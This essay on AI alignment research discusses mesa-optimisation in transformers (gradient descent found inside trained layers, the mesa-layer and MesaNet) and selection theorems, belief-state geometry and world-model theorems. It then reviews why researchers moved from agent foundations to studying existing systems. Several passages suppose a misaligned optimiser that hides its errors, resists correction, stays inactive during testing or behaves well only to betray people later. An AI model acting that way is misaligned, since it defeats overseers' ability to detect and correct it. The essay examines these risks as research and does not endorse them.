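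The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent. When the researchers gave it larger inputs than those used in training, its loss rose just as the loss of gradient descent did. This happens because a step size that suits small inputs is too large for big ones. If the examples were (3, 6) and (6, 12), the same step of 0.1 would take w from 0 to 9, far past the correct value of 2. A layer using exact least squares would not have failed in this way.

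The match also has a mathematical explanation. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the method that training found is the best available to a single layer of linear attention.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent run for the same number of steps. Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others, because a step small enough for the steep directions is too small for the rest. The deeper networks had learned to transform the inputs at each layer to reduce this difference. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced the networks' behaviour by adding this transformation to gradient descent. The match was worse for networks with softmax, which most language models use.

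A second study used training closer to that of language models. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained networks to predict the next item in artificial sequences, each with its own hidden rule. The early layers learned to pair each item with the one after it, which in effect built a set of training examples. The later layers fitted a model to those pairs. On all three types of sequence, a seven-layer transformer predicted about as well as seven steps of the method the researchers had derived mathematically.

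This explanation also accounted for a known fault of language models, which sometimes get worse after the first few examples in a prompt before they get better. The artificial networks did the same. Suppose a network that pairs neighbouring items reads the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, meaning the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) followed by the question 3. It will also form the false pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3). Least squares on all four pairs gives w = 26 / 25 = 1.04 and a prediction of 3.12 instead of 6. The researchers trained a separator to put between examples, and the networks' predictions improved considerably. This result is partly the kind of precedent Dewey had asked for, although the description of the algorithm came from analysis and the networks were small.

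### The mesa-layer

If transformers need many layers to approach the least-squares answer, a layer that computes it directly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues built one partly to test their explanation, and called it the mesa-layer. For single numbers, its prediction for a query q is

q × Σ(value × key) / (Σ(key²) + λ)

where the sums run over everything in the input so far. The number λ pulls the answer towards zero, which makes the layer less likely to fit noise. In the example, λ = 0 gives 3 × 10 / 5 = 6, and λ = 0.1 gives 5.88.

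The layer needs to store only the two sums, however long the input is. A third example, (3, 6), would add 18 to the first sum and 9 to the second, and the layer could then discard the example. In practice, each key is a list of numbers, so the sums become tables and the division becomes solving a system of linear equations.

On the artificial sequences, one mesa-layer beat six layers of linear attention. A two-layer network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer did best of all the networks tested, including the seven-layer transformers. This supports the explanation, but these sequences suited least squares very well, and ordinary text may not.

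The original mesa-layer was also impractical for language because it had to process text one token at a time during training. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) redesigned it to handle many positions at once, using the conjugate gradient method, a standard procedure from the early 1950s, to solve the equations by improving the answer step by step. The new layer can also forget earlier examples by shrinking both sums by an amount that depends on the current token. If it halved its sums of 10 and 5 before adding a new example (3, 9), w would be 2.78 instead of 2.64, so the latest example would count for more.

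They trained language models with up to a billion weights, changing only the type of attention layer and tuning the learning rate separately for each model. The table shows the largest models' percentage accuracy. Gated DeltaNet is related to the mesa-layer but needs less computation.

| Task | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs a longer context | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
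| Reasoning that needs little context | 50.5 | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| Recalling information from the input | 41.8 | 39.5 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

MesaNet did best on the unscrambling task, which tests learning from examples most directly, but the transformer did better than MesaNet on translation from examples. The second row is weak evidence about any of the models, because a transformer that had access to only four tokens at a time scored 49.6.

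The large gap in recall arises because each mesa-layer memory, with keys of 128 numbers, can hold at most 128 unrelated associations without errors, while an ordinary transformer keeps the key and value of every earlier token. MesaNet predicted text about as well as the transformer overall, but it did better near the beginning of a text and worse later on.

A mesa-layer that takes 30 solver steps needs roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as linear attention. Letting the solver stop once its answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine steps, with no loss in performance. Generating text was still reasonably fast, because moving data takes more of the time than arithmetic does. Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless call the extra computation MesaNet's biggest shortcoming.

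### Delta-rule layers in released models

Gated DeltaNet uses a much older and cheaper optimiser, the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. After each example, the rule compares the stored prediction with the actual value and corrects part of the error:

w ← w + β × (value − w × key) × key

Suppose a key of 1 first comes with a value of 2 and later with a value of 4, and β is 1. Linear attention would add the two values and store 6, while the delta rule replaces the 2 with the 4. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a delta-rule layer writes the prediction error into its memory, not the raw value. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on the latest example alone. On the two examples from before, with β = 0.1, the delta rule takes w to 0.2 and then to 0.92, which gives a prediction of 2.76. Real layers rescale their keys, so they can safely use larger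 values of β.

Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber put the delta rule into a transformer in 2021 and called the result DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet adds forgetting, and Kimi Delta Attention adds finer control over what the layer forgets. *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports that a model with 48 billion weights did better with a mixture of Kimi Delta Attention and full attention than with full attention alone. The mixture also cut the memory needed to store earlier text by up to 75%.

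By 2026 such layers had reached large released models:

- Qwen3.5, from February, has 397 billion weights and uses Gated DeltaNet, as Marie (2026) describes in *Qwen3.5*. About a quarter of its layers still use full attention.
- Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights that Ai2 announced in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), uses Gated DeltaNet in place of layers that could see only nearby text.
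- GLM-5.3-Flash uses Kimi Delta Attention, according to Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*.

Dborin (2026) notes in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention* that the latest Qwen and Kimi families both used delta-rule layers in July 2026. Granite and Nemotron instead use Mamba layers, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. Mamba layers add new information without correcting the old.

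Most of the layers in Qwen3.5 therefore run a small optimiser that engineers specified in advance. But DeltaNet came out before von Oswald's first study, which built on it, so these layers are not a success for the analysis of trained networks. They appeal to developers largely because they save memory and time on long texts. Only the mesa-layer came from analysing what training had found, though Marta Garnelo and Wojciech Czarnecki independently arrived at almost the same formula in 2023.

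### Do large language models learn this way?

Von Oswald's networks were trained on regression problems or artificial sequences, while language models are trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that results from such networks provide little evidence about language models. They tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights.

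Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but LLaMA's answers changed noticeably when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples of news stories labelled by topic. An optimiser that takes examples one at a time can also depend on their order. With β = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, for instance, the delta rule ends at 2.5 if a key of 1 is paired with 2 and then 4, and at 2 if it is paired with 4 and then 2. But LLaMA was much more sensitive to order than the one-at-a-time methods the researchers tried.

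They also taught LLaMA from the same examples in two ways, by putting them in the prompt and by changing the model's weights with gradient descent. The two methods produced quite different lists of likely next words, more different than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. Gradient descent also needed far more data. On the news task, its accuracy rose from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512, a level comparable to prompting with only a few. The prompt may have triggered an ability the model already had, instead of teaching it the task from scratch.

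Another argument from Shen and colleagues is less convincing. They noted that two of the weight matrices in von Oswald's construction would be more than 99.99% zeros in a model of LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's own matrices contain far fewer values near zero. But only the product of those two matrices affects the result, and many pairs of matrices without zeros have the same product.

These experiments are strong evidence against Damai Dai and colleagues' claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the model runs a small regression somewhere inside, because Shen and colleagues changed either the whole model or one set of weights in a single layer, and they acknowledge that they could not search every part.

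Another candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier item similar to the current one and copies what came after it. In the example, it would find that 2 is the closest input to 3 and answer 4. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that transformers with softmax may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which gives more weight to examples similar to the new case. Different networks may use different methods, and a large model may use several.

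Engineers programmed MesaNet's layers to solve a least-squares problem, so they do this regardless of what LLaMA does. Like batch normalisation, MesaNet can be useful even if the idea behind it is wrong or only true in special cases.

### The objective is still hidden

Engineers know exactly what a mesa-layer calculates, but not what the numbers in the calculation represent. Training sets the keys, the values and the rate of forgetting. A key of 2 with a value of 4 could stand for a person and a city, or for something that people have no word for. Between the mesa-layers, ordinary layers transform these numbers in ways that nobody designed. Von Oswald and colleagues write that training discovers the objectives in MesaNet but not the optimisers.

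If a network has the wrong objective, a better solver would only make it more competent at pursuing that objective. People can read the search but not what guides it, as with the program that runs minimax on a trained network's estimates.

Delta-rule models need the same kinds of analysis as other networks, because knowing the update rule is not enough to make a model understandable. *DeltaTrace* (2026) presents a method to calculate how much each earlier token contributed to a model's answer. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the method has to trace each contribution back through every later change to the memory. Knowing the update rule helps because its equations can be used for the tracing.

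### Fitting data is not the same as pursuing a goal

A mesa-layer is an internal optimiser in the sense that it finds the numbers that score best on an explicit objective, but that objective is only to fit the keys and values in the current text. The layer doesn't evaluate actions or predict their consequences, and its memory resets with each new text. It has less in common with an agent than the Sokoban network does.

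The two kinds of optimiser also go wrong differently. Suppose the examples are (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the real rule is to square the input. Least squares gives w = 9 / 5 = 1.8 and predicts 5.4 at x = 3 instead of 9. The layer will not try to make this prediction come true, hide the error or prevent anyone from correcting it. An agent with the wrong goal might do all of these if they helped it achieve that goal.

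A network could still use accurate regression as one part of a larger system that pursues goals. An agent that plans needs to predict the results of its actions, and a layer that learns quickly from recent experience would help it do so. So programming an optimiser into each layer does not stop training from producing another that spans many layers. MesaNet's designers measured how well it handled language and did not look for planning, so their work did not test Shlegeris's hope that programming an optimiser directly would make mesa-optimisers unnecessary.

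### Who can take the credit

Analysis showed that training produces gradient descent in some networks, along with a correction for curvature that the researchers had not expected. It also gave them a reason to build the mesa-layer and a test of whether it should work. Theory alone had not provided any of this. The researchers still call their result a "toy model" of mesa-optimisation.

The analysts could recognise what they found because the mathematics was already in textbooks. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote about least squares in the early nineteenth century, and the delta rule and the conjugate gradient method were both more than 60 years old. Someone who had never heard of gradient descent could have seen only a pattern of numbers along a diagonal in the same trained weights. The researchers also designed the mesa-layer in the order that Soares recommended for AI as a whole, first stating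 what an ideal layer would compute and then finding a practical way to compute it.

None of this required a theory of rational agency. A supporter of such theories could object that least squares has a Bayesian justification, as von Oswald and colleagues themselves point out. If the errors follow a bell curve and small weights are more likely than large ones before any data is seen, the mesa-layer's answer is the most probable weight given the data. But von Oswald and colleagues needed only standard statistics, which both sides accept. They didn't need decision theory or logical uncertainty, because their networks made no decisions and their regression problems were small enough to solve exactly.

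## Can a theory of agency guide the analysis of trained networks?

Von Oswald and colleagues recognised least squares inside a trained network because textbooks already described it. A theory of agency might help analysts in the same way by describing the parts an internal optimiser should have. Analysts could then look for those parts in networks that were not designed from the theory.

### A theory that takes in any agent

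Wentworth was working towards the most ambitious of the three cases that riceissa listed, a theory that can analyse any agent. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* he had already asked how far agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like architecture. Designers can mostly ignore this question because they choose the architecture, but it matters a great deal to someone who has only a trained network.

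In 2021 Wentworth proposed to answer such questions with "selection theorems". These are theorems about what structure agents will have if some process, such as natural selection, a market or gradient descent, keeps the ones that do well. One of his examples was the Kelly criterion, a rule for betting. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a winning bet pays even money. A gambler who stakes 20% of their money on heads at every toss gains about 2% per toss in the long run. One who stakes 50% loses about 3% per toss, although the odds are favourable, because each loss leaves less money for later bets. An observer can predict, without knowing how any of the gamblers think, that after enough tosses almost all the money will belong to those who stake about 20%.

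Wentworth hoped that theorems of this kind would show when training produces unwanted optimisers and what to look for inside a network to find them. He thought the main obstacle was that people didn't know what kind of thing to look for.

Kosoy objected to such a theory on the basis of Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding what arbitrary programs will do. But she added that analysts would need at least some constraints on the agent's design. Training provides some, because a trained network has a known architecture and reached its weights through many small changes that tended to lower a loss. Gradient descent does not directly favour the kind of elaborate harmful routine that a programmer could write to stay inactive during testing, though it might produce one as a side effect of something useful. Rice's theorem does not rule out a selection theorem, which has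 to cover only the systems that training is likely to produce.

Demski's answer was to settle for approximate predictions. He thought people would eventually understand rationality precisely enough to build an agent from the ground up. He distinguished this from understanding rational agents well enough to predict roughly what one would do before anyone built or ran it. Theories that make such predictions would have to be much more approximate, he said, because nobody can be sure exactly what a learning system will learn on a complex problem. A theorem that identifies what a network must keep track of can make a useful prediction of this kind, even if it doesn't determine the network's outputs.

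### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, took a prediction of this kind from computational mechanics, a theory of what an ideal predictor has to remember about the past. They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and output a letter at each step. An observer who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state, but can give each state a probability. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

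Their first process, Mess3, has three states and three letters. At each step the machine stays in its current state with a probability of 90% and moves to each of the others with a probability of 5%. It then outputs its new state's own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. Suppose the reader starts with no idea of the state and sees an A followed by a B:

| Reader's belief | State A | State B | State C |
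|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After seeing A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Allowing for a possible move | 77.3% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| After seeing B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

For the last row, the reader multiplies each probability by the chance of a B in that state, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. If the letters had come in the opposite order, state A would have a probability of 59.3% and state B 35.5%.

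Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The belief states for every possible sequence of Mess3, plotted this way, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next letter would contain this fractal, and that a linear formula could recover it from the activations.

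Their transformer had four layers and 64 activations per position. Linear regression on the final activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so a typical point was about 0.02 from its correct place. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the method.

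Mess3 can't show whether the network stores beliefs, because a linear formula also converts its next-letter probabilities into beliefs, so a network that stored only those probabilities would pass the same test. The second process, RRXOR, is more informative. It outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. After seeing the first bit of a group, a reader gives the second a 50% chance of being 1 whatever the first was, but has to remember the first to predict the third.

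Shai and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of belief states in the transformer's activations. They compared these with the distances between the correct beliefs and with the distances between the correct next-bit predictions. The fit was much closer for the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) than for the next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that matter only for later predictions. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers.

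Without the theory, analysts would probably not have looked for a fractal among 64 columns of numbers. They have made other discoveries without it. In 2022, for example, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find the positions of the pieces in a network trained on the board game Othello. Shai and colleagues can explain this result afterwards. When the whole board is visible, the position determines what can happen next, so it serves as the belief state.

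The experiment also found more than the theory predicted. Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly, and its belief states did not have the linear pattern. An ideal predictor has to keep the information in some form, but the convenient linear pattern is a property of the networks that gradient descent finds. This supports the reply to Kosoy, since a method that fails on some possible networks can still work on trained ones.

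### Larger models and interacting agents

Shai and colleagues used processes with at most five hidden states, and they did not test whether the transformer uses its belief states to update its predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addressed the mechanism with a theory of how the attention layers modify the ideal updates.

The best evidence from large models comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models, the largest with 9 billion weights, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers had invented 30 of these for the study, so the language models had almost certainly never seen them. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled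 off. After that, linear probes could recover the belief states from the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered the belief states more accurately than is possible from the correct next-letter probabilities alone.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one. Doing this in the last third of the layers moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. However, they could not establish whether the part of a belief that goes beyond the next letter influences later predictions. The main model they studied typically did only about as well as a predictor that looks at just the last three to five letters. Its activations often contained the information for better predictions than it made, much as the chess network sometimes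 worked out a winning move and then played another.

Researchers have found belief states in large models, but only with artificial data that those models predict well. Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so researchers can't calculate the correct belief states to compare with the activations. Shai and colleagues expect that belief states for realistic data would need more dimensions than the network has, and that the network would have to compress them in some unknown way.

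In *Beliefs in feedback*, the follow-up closest to agency, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on records of simulated agents reacting to one another. The theory predicted that a transformer could keep a separate belief state for each agent, which is much more compact than one joint belief. For example, if two agents have three hidden states each and one of them has three possible actions, a joint belief takes 26 numbers, while separate beliefs take 10. Probes recovered the separate beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. In the main test, they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, and this moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. Some other processes were much harder to steer.

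The "agents" in this study are machines with a memory that turn inputs into outputs, and they need not have goals. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two streams of data can be described as two such machines interacting. Finding this structure in a transformer therefore doesn't show that the transformer has detected agents in the ordinary sense. Similarly, finding a utility function that fits some behaviour doesn't show that anything is maximising it.

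Another limitation matters more for safety. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that analysing the ideal learner does not predict whether or how a network will generalise to sequences not seen in training. An internal optimiser is most dangerous in situations that training did not cover.

### What a capable agent must know

An agent must choose actions as well as make predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces theorems about what this requires back to the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this theorem proves much less than its famous claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Under the theorem, even a controller that always takes the same action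 can count as a "model".

Their own theorem concerns a world model in a stricter sense, a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random.
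- Someone gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, an observer can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

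√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.19 if the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, and at most 0.06 if it can handle goals with 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it 80% of the time. The observer gives the agent a choice of two goals: press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. The chance of seven openings or fewer is 32%, and the chance of eight or fewer is 62%. An ideal agent will therefore press blue when k is 7 and red when k is 8. The observer raises k until the agent switches, and so learns that the door opens about eight times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, so the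 error bound depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for its next step doesn't need such a model. It can choose the action most likely to open the door without encoding whether the chance is 20% or 80%.

The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records of random actions became competent at longer goals. Every agent still failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's last condition. A simplified version of the method nevertheless recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents improved.

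### Agents that are good at some things

The experiment was encouraging because no realistic agent is good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for agents that react only to the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is perfect, its worst failure rate across goals approaches 100% as the goals get longer. Small weaknesses compound over many steps. If an agent's chance of completing some step is 1% below the best possible, and a goal requires that step 100 times, its chance of success is 37% of the best possible.

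Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, such as the login step on a website, and their guarantee about the agent's model covers only the transitions where the agent passes. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so people can use it to check an agent's knowledge against their own, but not to learn anything new.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explicitly takes up Wentworth's idea of selection and requires only that an agent perform well on average. Suppose an agent must choose between a bet that wins 80% of the time and one that wins 20% of the time. If it picks the worse bet one time in ten, it wins 74% of the time, which is 7.5% below the best possible rate. If the chances are 51% and 49%, always picking the worse bet puts it only about 4% below the best. To perform well on average, the agent must therefore distinguish situations where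 a mistake would greatly lower its chance of winning, but it can ignore the rest.

The same reasoning applies when the agent can't see everything. Its memory must then distinguish histories that call for clearly different bets, so it needs something like the belief states that Shai and colleagues found. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the original theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random.

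These theorems give analysts a reason to expect a world model in any agent that plans well, and they bound how inaccurate that model can be. Manheim and Filan wanted this kind of error bar from a theory of agency. The method also needs no access to the weights, which helps when a company keeps them secret. But researchers had already found signs of world models in networks by probing, and the Sokoban studies did not depend on the theorems.

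The theorems also don't show where in a network to look. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but they point out that this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, but it would not fit in a real network because the number of possible goals grows far too quickly with their length. A trained network must therefore use something more compact, but the theorem does not specify its form. The experiment with 20 states also does not show that the method would work on a large language model, whose surroundings have no short list of states.

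### From beliefs to goals

Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three methods. Each method finds an agent's behaviour, goal or world model, and requires the other two to be known. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model, and their method derives the world model from behaviour and a goal.

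People may know only an internal optimiser's behaviour. If an observer assumed that Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent was looking for doors, and then saw it walk to a red object instead, they would conclude that its map was wrong. The agent actually had the right map but the wrong goal.

Belief states don't solve this problem either. A network that predicts an author's next word well may need to track what the author wants, but the author's goal could be quite different from anything the network itself pursues.

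Some selection theorems concern goals. According to the best known of these, an agent that never accepts a combination of bets that is certain to leave it worse off must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Wentworth thought their hidden assumptions were too strong for real agents, especially the assumption that the agent has no internal state.

Suppose someone changes jobs only if the new one is at least as good in both pay and free time, and better in one of them. They would not switch in either direction between a job with $50,000 and 30 free hours a week and one with $60,000 and 20 free hours. If they had a single utility function, they would have to value the two jobs equally, so raising the first salary to $51,000 should make them prefer the first job. But they still wouldn't leave the second job for it, because they would lose pay. Which job they end up with depends on where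 they started, but nobody can exploit them through a series of trades, because they never accept less pay or less free time.

The theorem for agents with an internal state allows several utility functions, each of which can veto a change. An analyst who relied on the simpler theorem would search a network for one overall score and might overlook a goal of this form. The newer theorem gives the analyst this further possibility to look for, but very little information about the internal architecture that would implement such a goal.

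Shah doubted that HRAD would help with real systems, but he was more favourable towards selection theorems because he thought their assumptions were quite likely to hold. He found it plausible that the theorems could help people learn something about how AI systems will behave, though he was more excited about studying the particular ways people might develop advanced AI.

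## Why did most safety researchers choose to study existing systems?

Most AI safety researchers came to share Shah's preference for studying existing systems. MIRI set out its theoretical agenda in 2014, but by 2026 agent foundations was a small part of the field, and most researchers trained, tested or examined language models. Many had expected theory to arrive too late, or to produce AI that nobody would use, and people can now compare those predictions with what happened. Funding and career incentives also encouraged researchers to make this choice.

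### Would theory arrive in time?

Shah and Demski both doubted that a better theory of rationality would come soon enough to affect real AI systems. Demski worked on one anyway because he saw even less hope without it and thought his skills would be most useful there.

Two people can agree about timing and still choose different work. Suppose a theory has a 5% chance of arriving in time, and would then raise the chance of a good outcome by 40 percentage points. Work on the theory is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. A researcher should therefore study existing systems if they think that could add 10 points, but work on the theory if they think it could add only 1. So Shah and Demski disagreed mainly about how much the alternatives to theory could help.

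Christiano was fairly hopeful about solving problems on paper. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he said cleanly stated algorithmic problems are usually either impossible or solvable without enormous effort. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that people could work out AI safety on paper in advance. But he meant the problem of aligning systems like the existing ones, which doesn't require an account of ideal reasoning.

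Shah's doubt looks right so far. Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, accepts in *What Just Happened* that developers have come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Logical induction is ten years old and still has no practical version. But this record is only weak evidence of how fast theory could have advanced, because few people worked on it. Judging Shah's doubt this way also takes the speed of AI progress as given, though Ngo argues that safety researchers helped to increase it.

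### Competing with opaque systems

Christiano wanted safe AI to be competitive, meaning nearly as efficient as any other AI people could build. If a safe design costs 5% more to run, laws or cautious customers might make up the difference. If it costs ten times as much, a company using it can do only a tenth of the work for the same money, and its rivals will probably outcompete it. He therefore wanted to make the most effective methods safe.

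According to AI Impacts, MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Wei Dai recalls that by about 2016 it hoped for a limited system that could perform one decisive task and so stop others from building something dangerous. Such a system would not have to match its rivals at everything, but Christiano pointed out in the discussion of *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* that it would still have to come close enough to gain a decisive advantage.

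Dai replied to Christiano that theory might draw mainstream research away from opaque designs. Those designs are hard to compete with safely, because people who don't understand how a system works can't copy its computation without the risk of copying whatever is dangerous in it. Under Christiano's plan, careful developers would always face rivals who let their AI use any technique that worked. Another commenter thought either plan could in principle solve this problem, but both were very unlikely to. Soares had told this commenter that he hoped for insights like Judea Pearl's diagrams of cause and effect, which would make AI better and easier to understand. The commenter had seen no good argument for expecting such insights.

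As LeCun complained, most machine learning researchers once dropped neural networks for methods with better guarantees. They came back when networks performed better. To draw the field away from opaque designs, a theory would therefore have to improve performance, and no theory of rational agency had done that by 2026.

Christiano was right about which systems people would build, but that doesn't settle how to understand them. Ngo points out that Christiano drew a contrast between aligning AI built with familiar methods and gaining a deep understanding of intelligence, as if the second were useful only for building a different kind of AI. People could also use a theory to align a network trained in the usual way. The need to stay competitive is a strong argument against designing the whole system from theory, but not against using theory to find and correct an optimiser inside a competitive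 system.

### Were existing methods good enough?

Researchers also had less reason to wait for theory if ordinary methods were likely to work. Dewey thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising than HRAD, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He quoted Christiano's argument that such training need not be perfect, because even an AI with a rough idea of human preferences would know that people don't want it to kill or manipulate them. It would ask for guidance, and its understanding would improve from there.

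That argument assumes that the AI acts on what it knows about people's preferences. A network can represent what someone wants while pursuing something else. MIRI's researchers feared this outcome and compared training to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans with many other goals. Christiano told AI Impacts that the comparison did not make him as pessimistic, because he thought people could probably breed friendly, docile animals somewhat smarter than humans. He was also more optimistic than MIRI about interpretability, formal checks on networks, and training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. He would worry more if modest efforts failed to prevent an AI from behaving well only so that it could betray people later.

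Some researchers have since grown more confident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. But the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. METR's reviewers were reassured about Anthropic's models mainly by the models' limited capabilities. Good behaviour from current systems is evidence that the methods work on them, but much weaker evidence that they would work on an optimiser capable enough to hide its aims.

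### Reviewers and funders

Dewey's essay shows how these judgements affected funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to assess five HRAD papers. The reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other technical research, although Open Philanthropy called this conclusion particularly tentative. Some of its advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

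Dewey gave mature HRAD work only a 20% chance of helping significantly, partly because of the reviews and the advisers' views, and partly because he doubted that the theory would apply to early advanced systems at all, since he knew of no precedent. His estimate fell to 10% when he allowed for other alignment research, which implies that he expected other work to make the theory unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would have helped.

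Dewey concluded that MIRI's unfamiliar writing style and its position outside universities were not the main reasons for the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm. He took seriously the possibility that researchers might have rejected good work for such reasons, because he thought this had happened to MIRI's decision theory. He considered that theory a significant advance in philosophy, but few professional philosophers had taken it up. The HRAD reviewers, however, had mostly described the papers accurately, and some called one of them novel and impressive. AI researchers had also welcomed other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that let people correct them.

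A commenter replied that all four technical advisers on the MIRI grant (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Two of them worked at OpenAI, which also received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Another commenter defended the choice of Christiano, who had begun with MIRI's approach and knew it better than almost anyone outside the organisation. The first commenter then listed other outsiders who knew the work well, including Demski and Kosoy. Four people with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes, though this doesn't show that the advisers were wrong. Dewey called their assessment probably his most important piece of evidence on this point.

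Even a 10% chance that HRAD would be very useful could justify a lot of research. One commenter thought that at those odds as many people as possible should work on it. Dewey wanted enough HRAD research to continue that people could find out whether they had underrated it, and thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from drawing more people into the field, and HRAD attracted few.

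This reasoning can reinforce itself, because a subject with few supporters gets less money, which makes it harder to attract more supporters. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy's grants in 2017 included $3.75 million for MIRI, almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. MIRI received about 9% of these three amounts combined.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI itself moved away from the 2014 agenda. In November 2018, Soares announced that the institute had begun new research directions alongside agent foundations and would keep most of its results private by default. Ngo credits MIRI with giving up prestige through this secrecy because it worried that its results might speed up AI. The policy also meant that outsiders could not judge the research.

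In December 2020 MIRI reported that the new directions had made limited progress and that its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In January 2024 it ranked policy and communications ahead of research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Members of its agent foundations team left that year. According to *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's summary, MIRI considered disaster about 99% likely and would try to stop all research on human-level AI, knowing that it would probably fail.

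MIRI had come to agree with Shah about the timing, but it tried to gain more time instead of turning to existing systems. Its change of course is evidence that the theory was progressing too slowly to meet the deadline MIRI expected. It is weaker evidence about whether the theory was mistaken, since the directions MIRI reported as disappointing in 2020 were the newer, mostly private ones.

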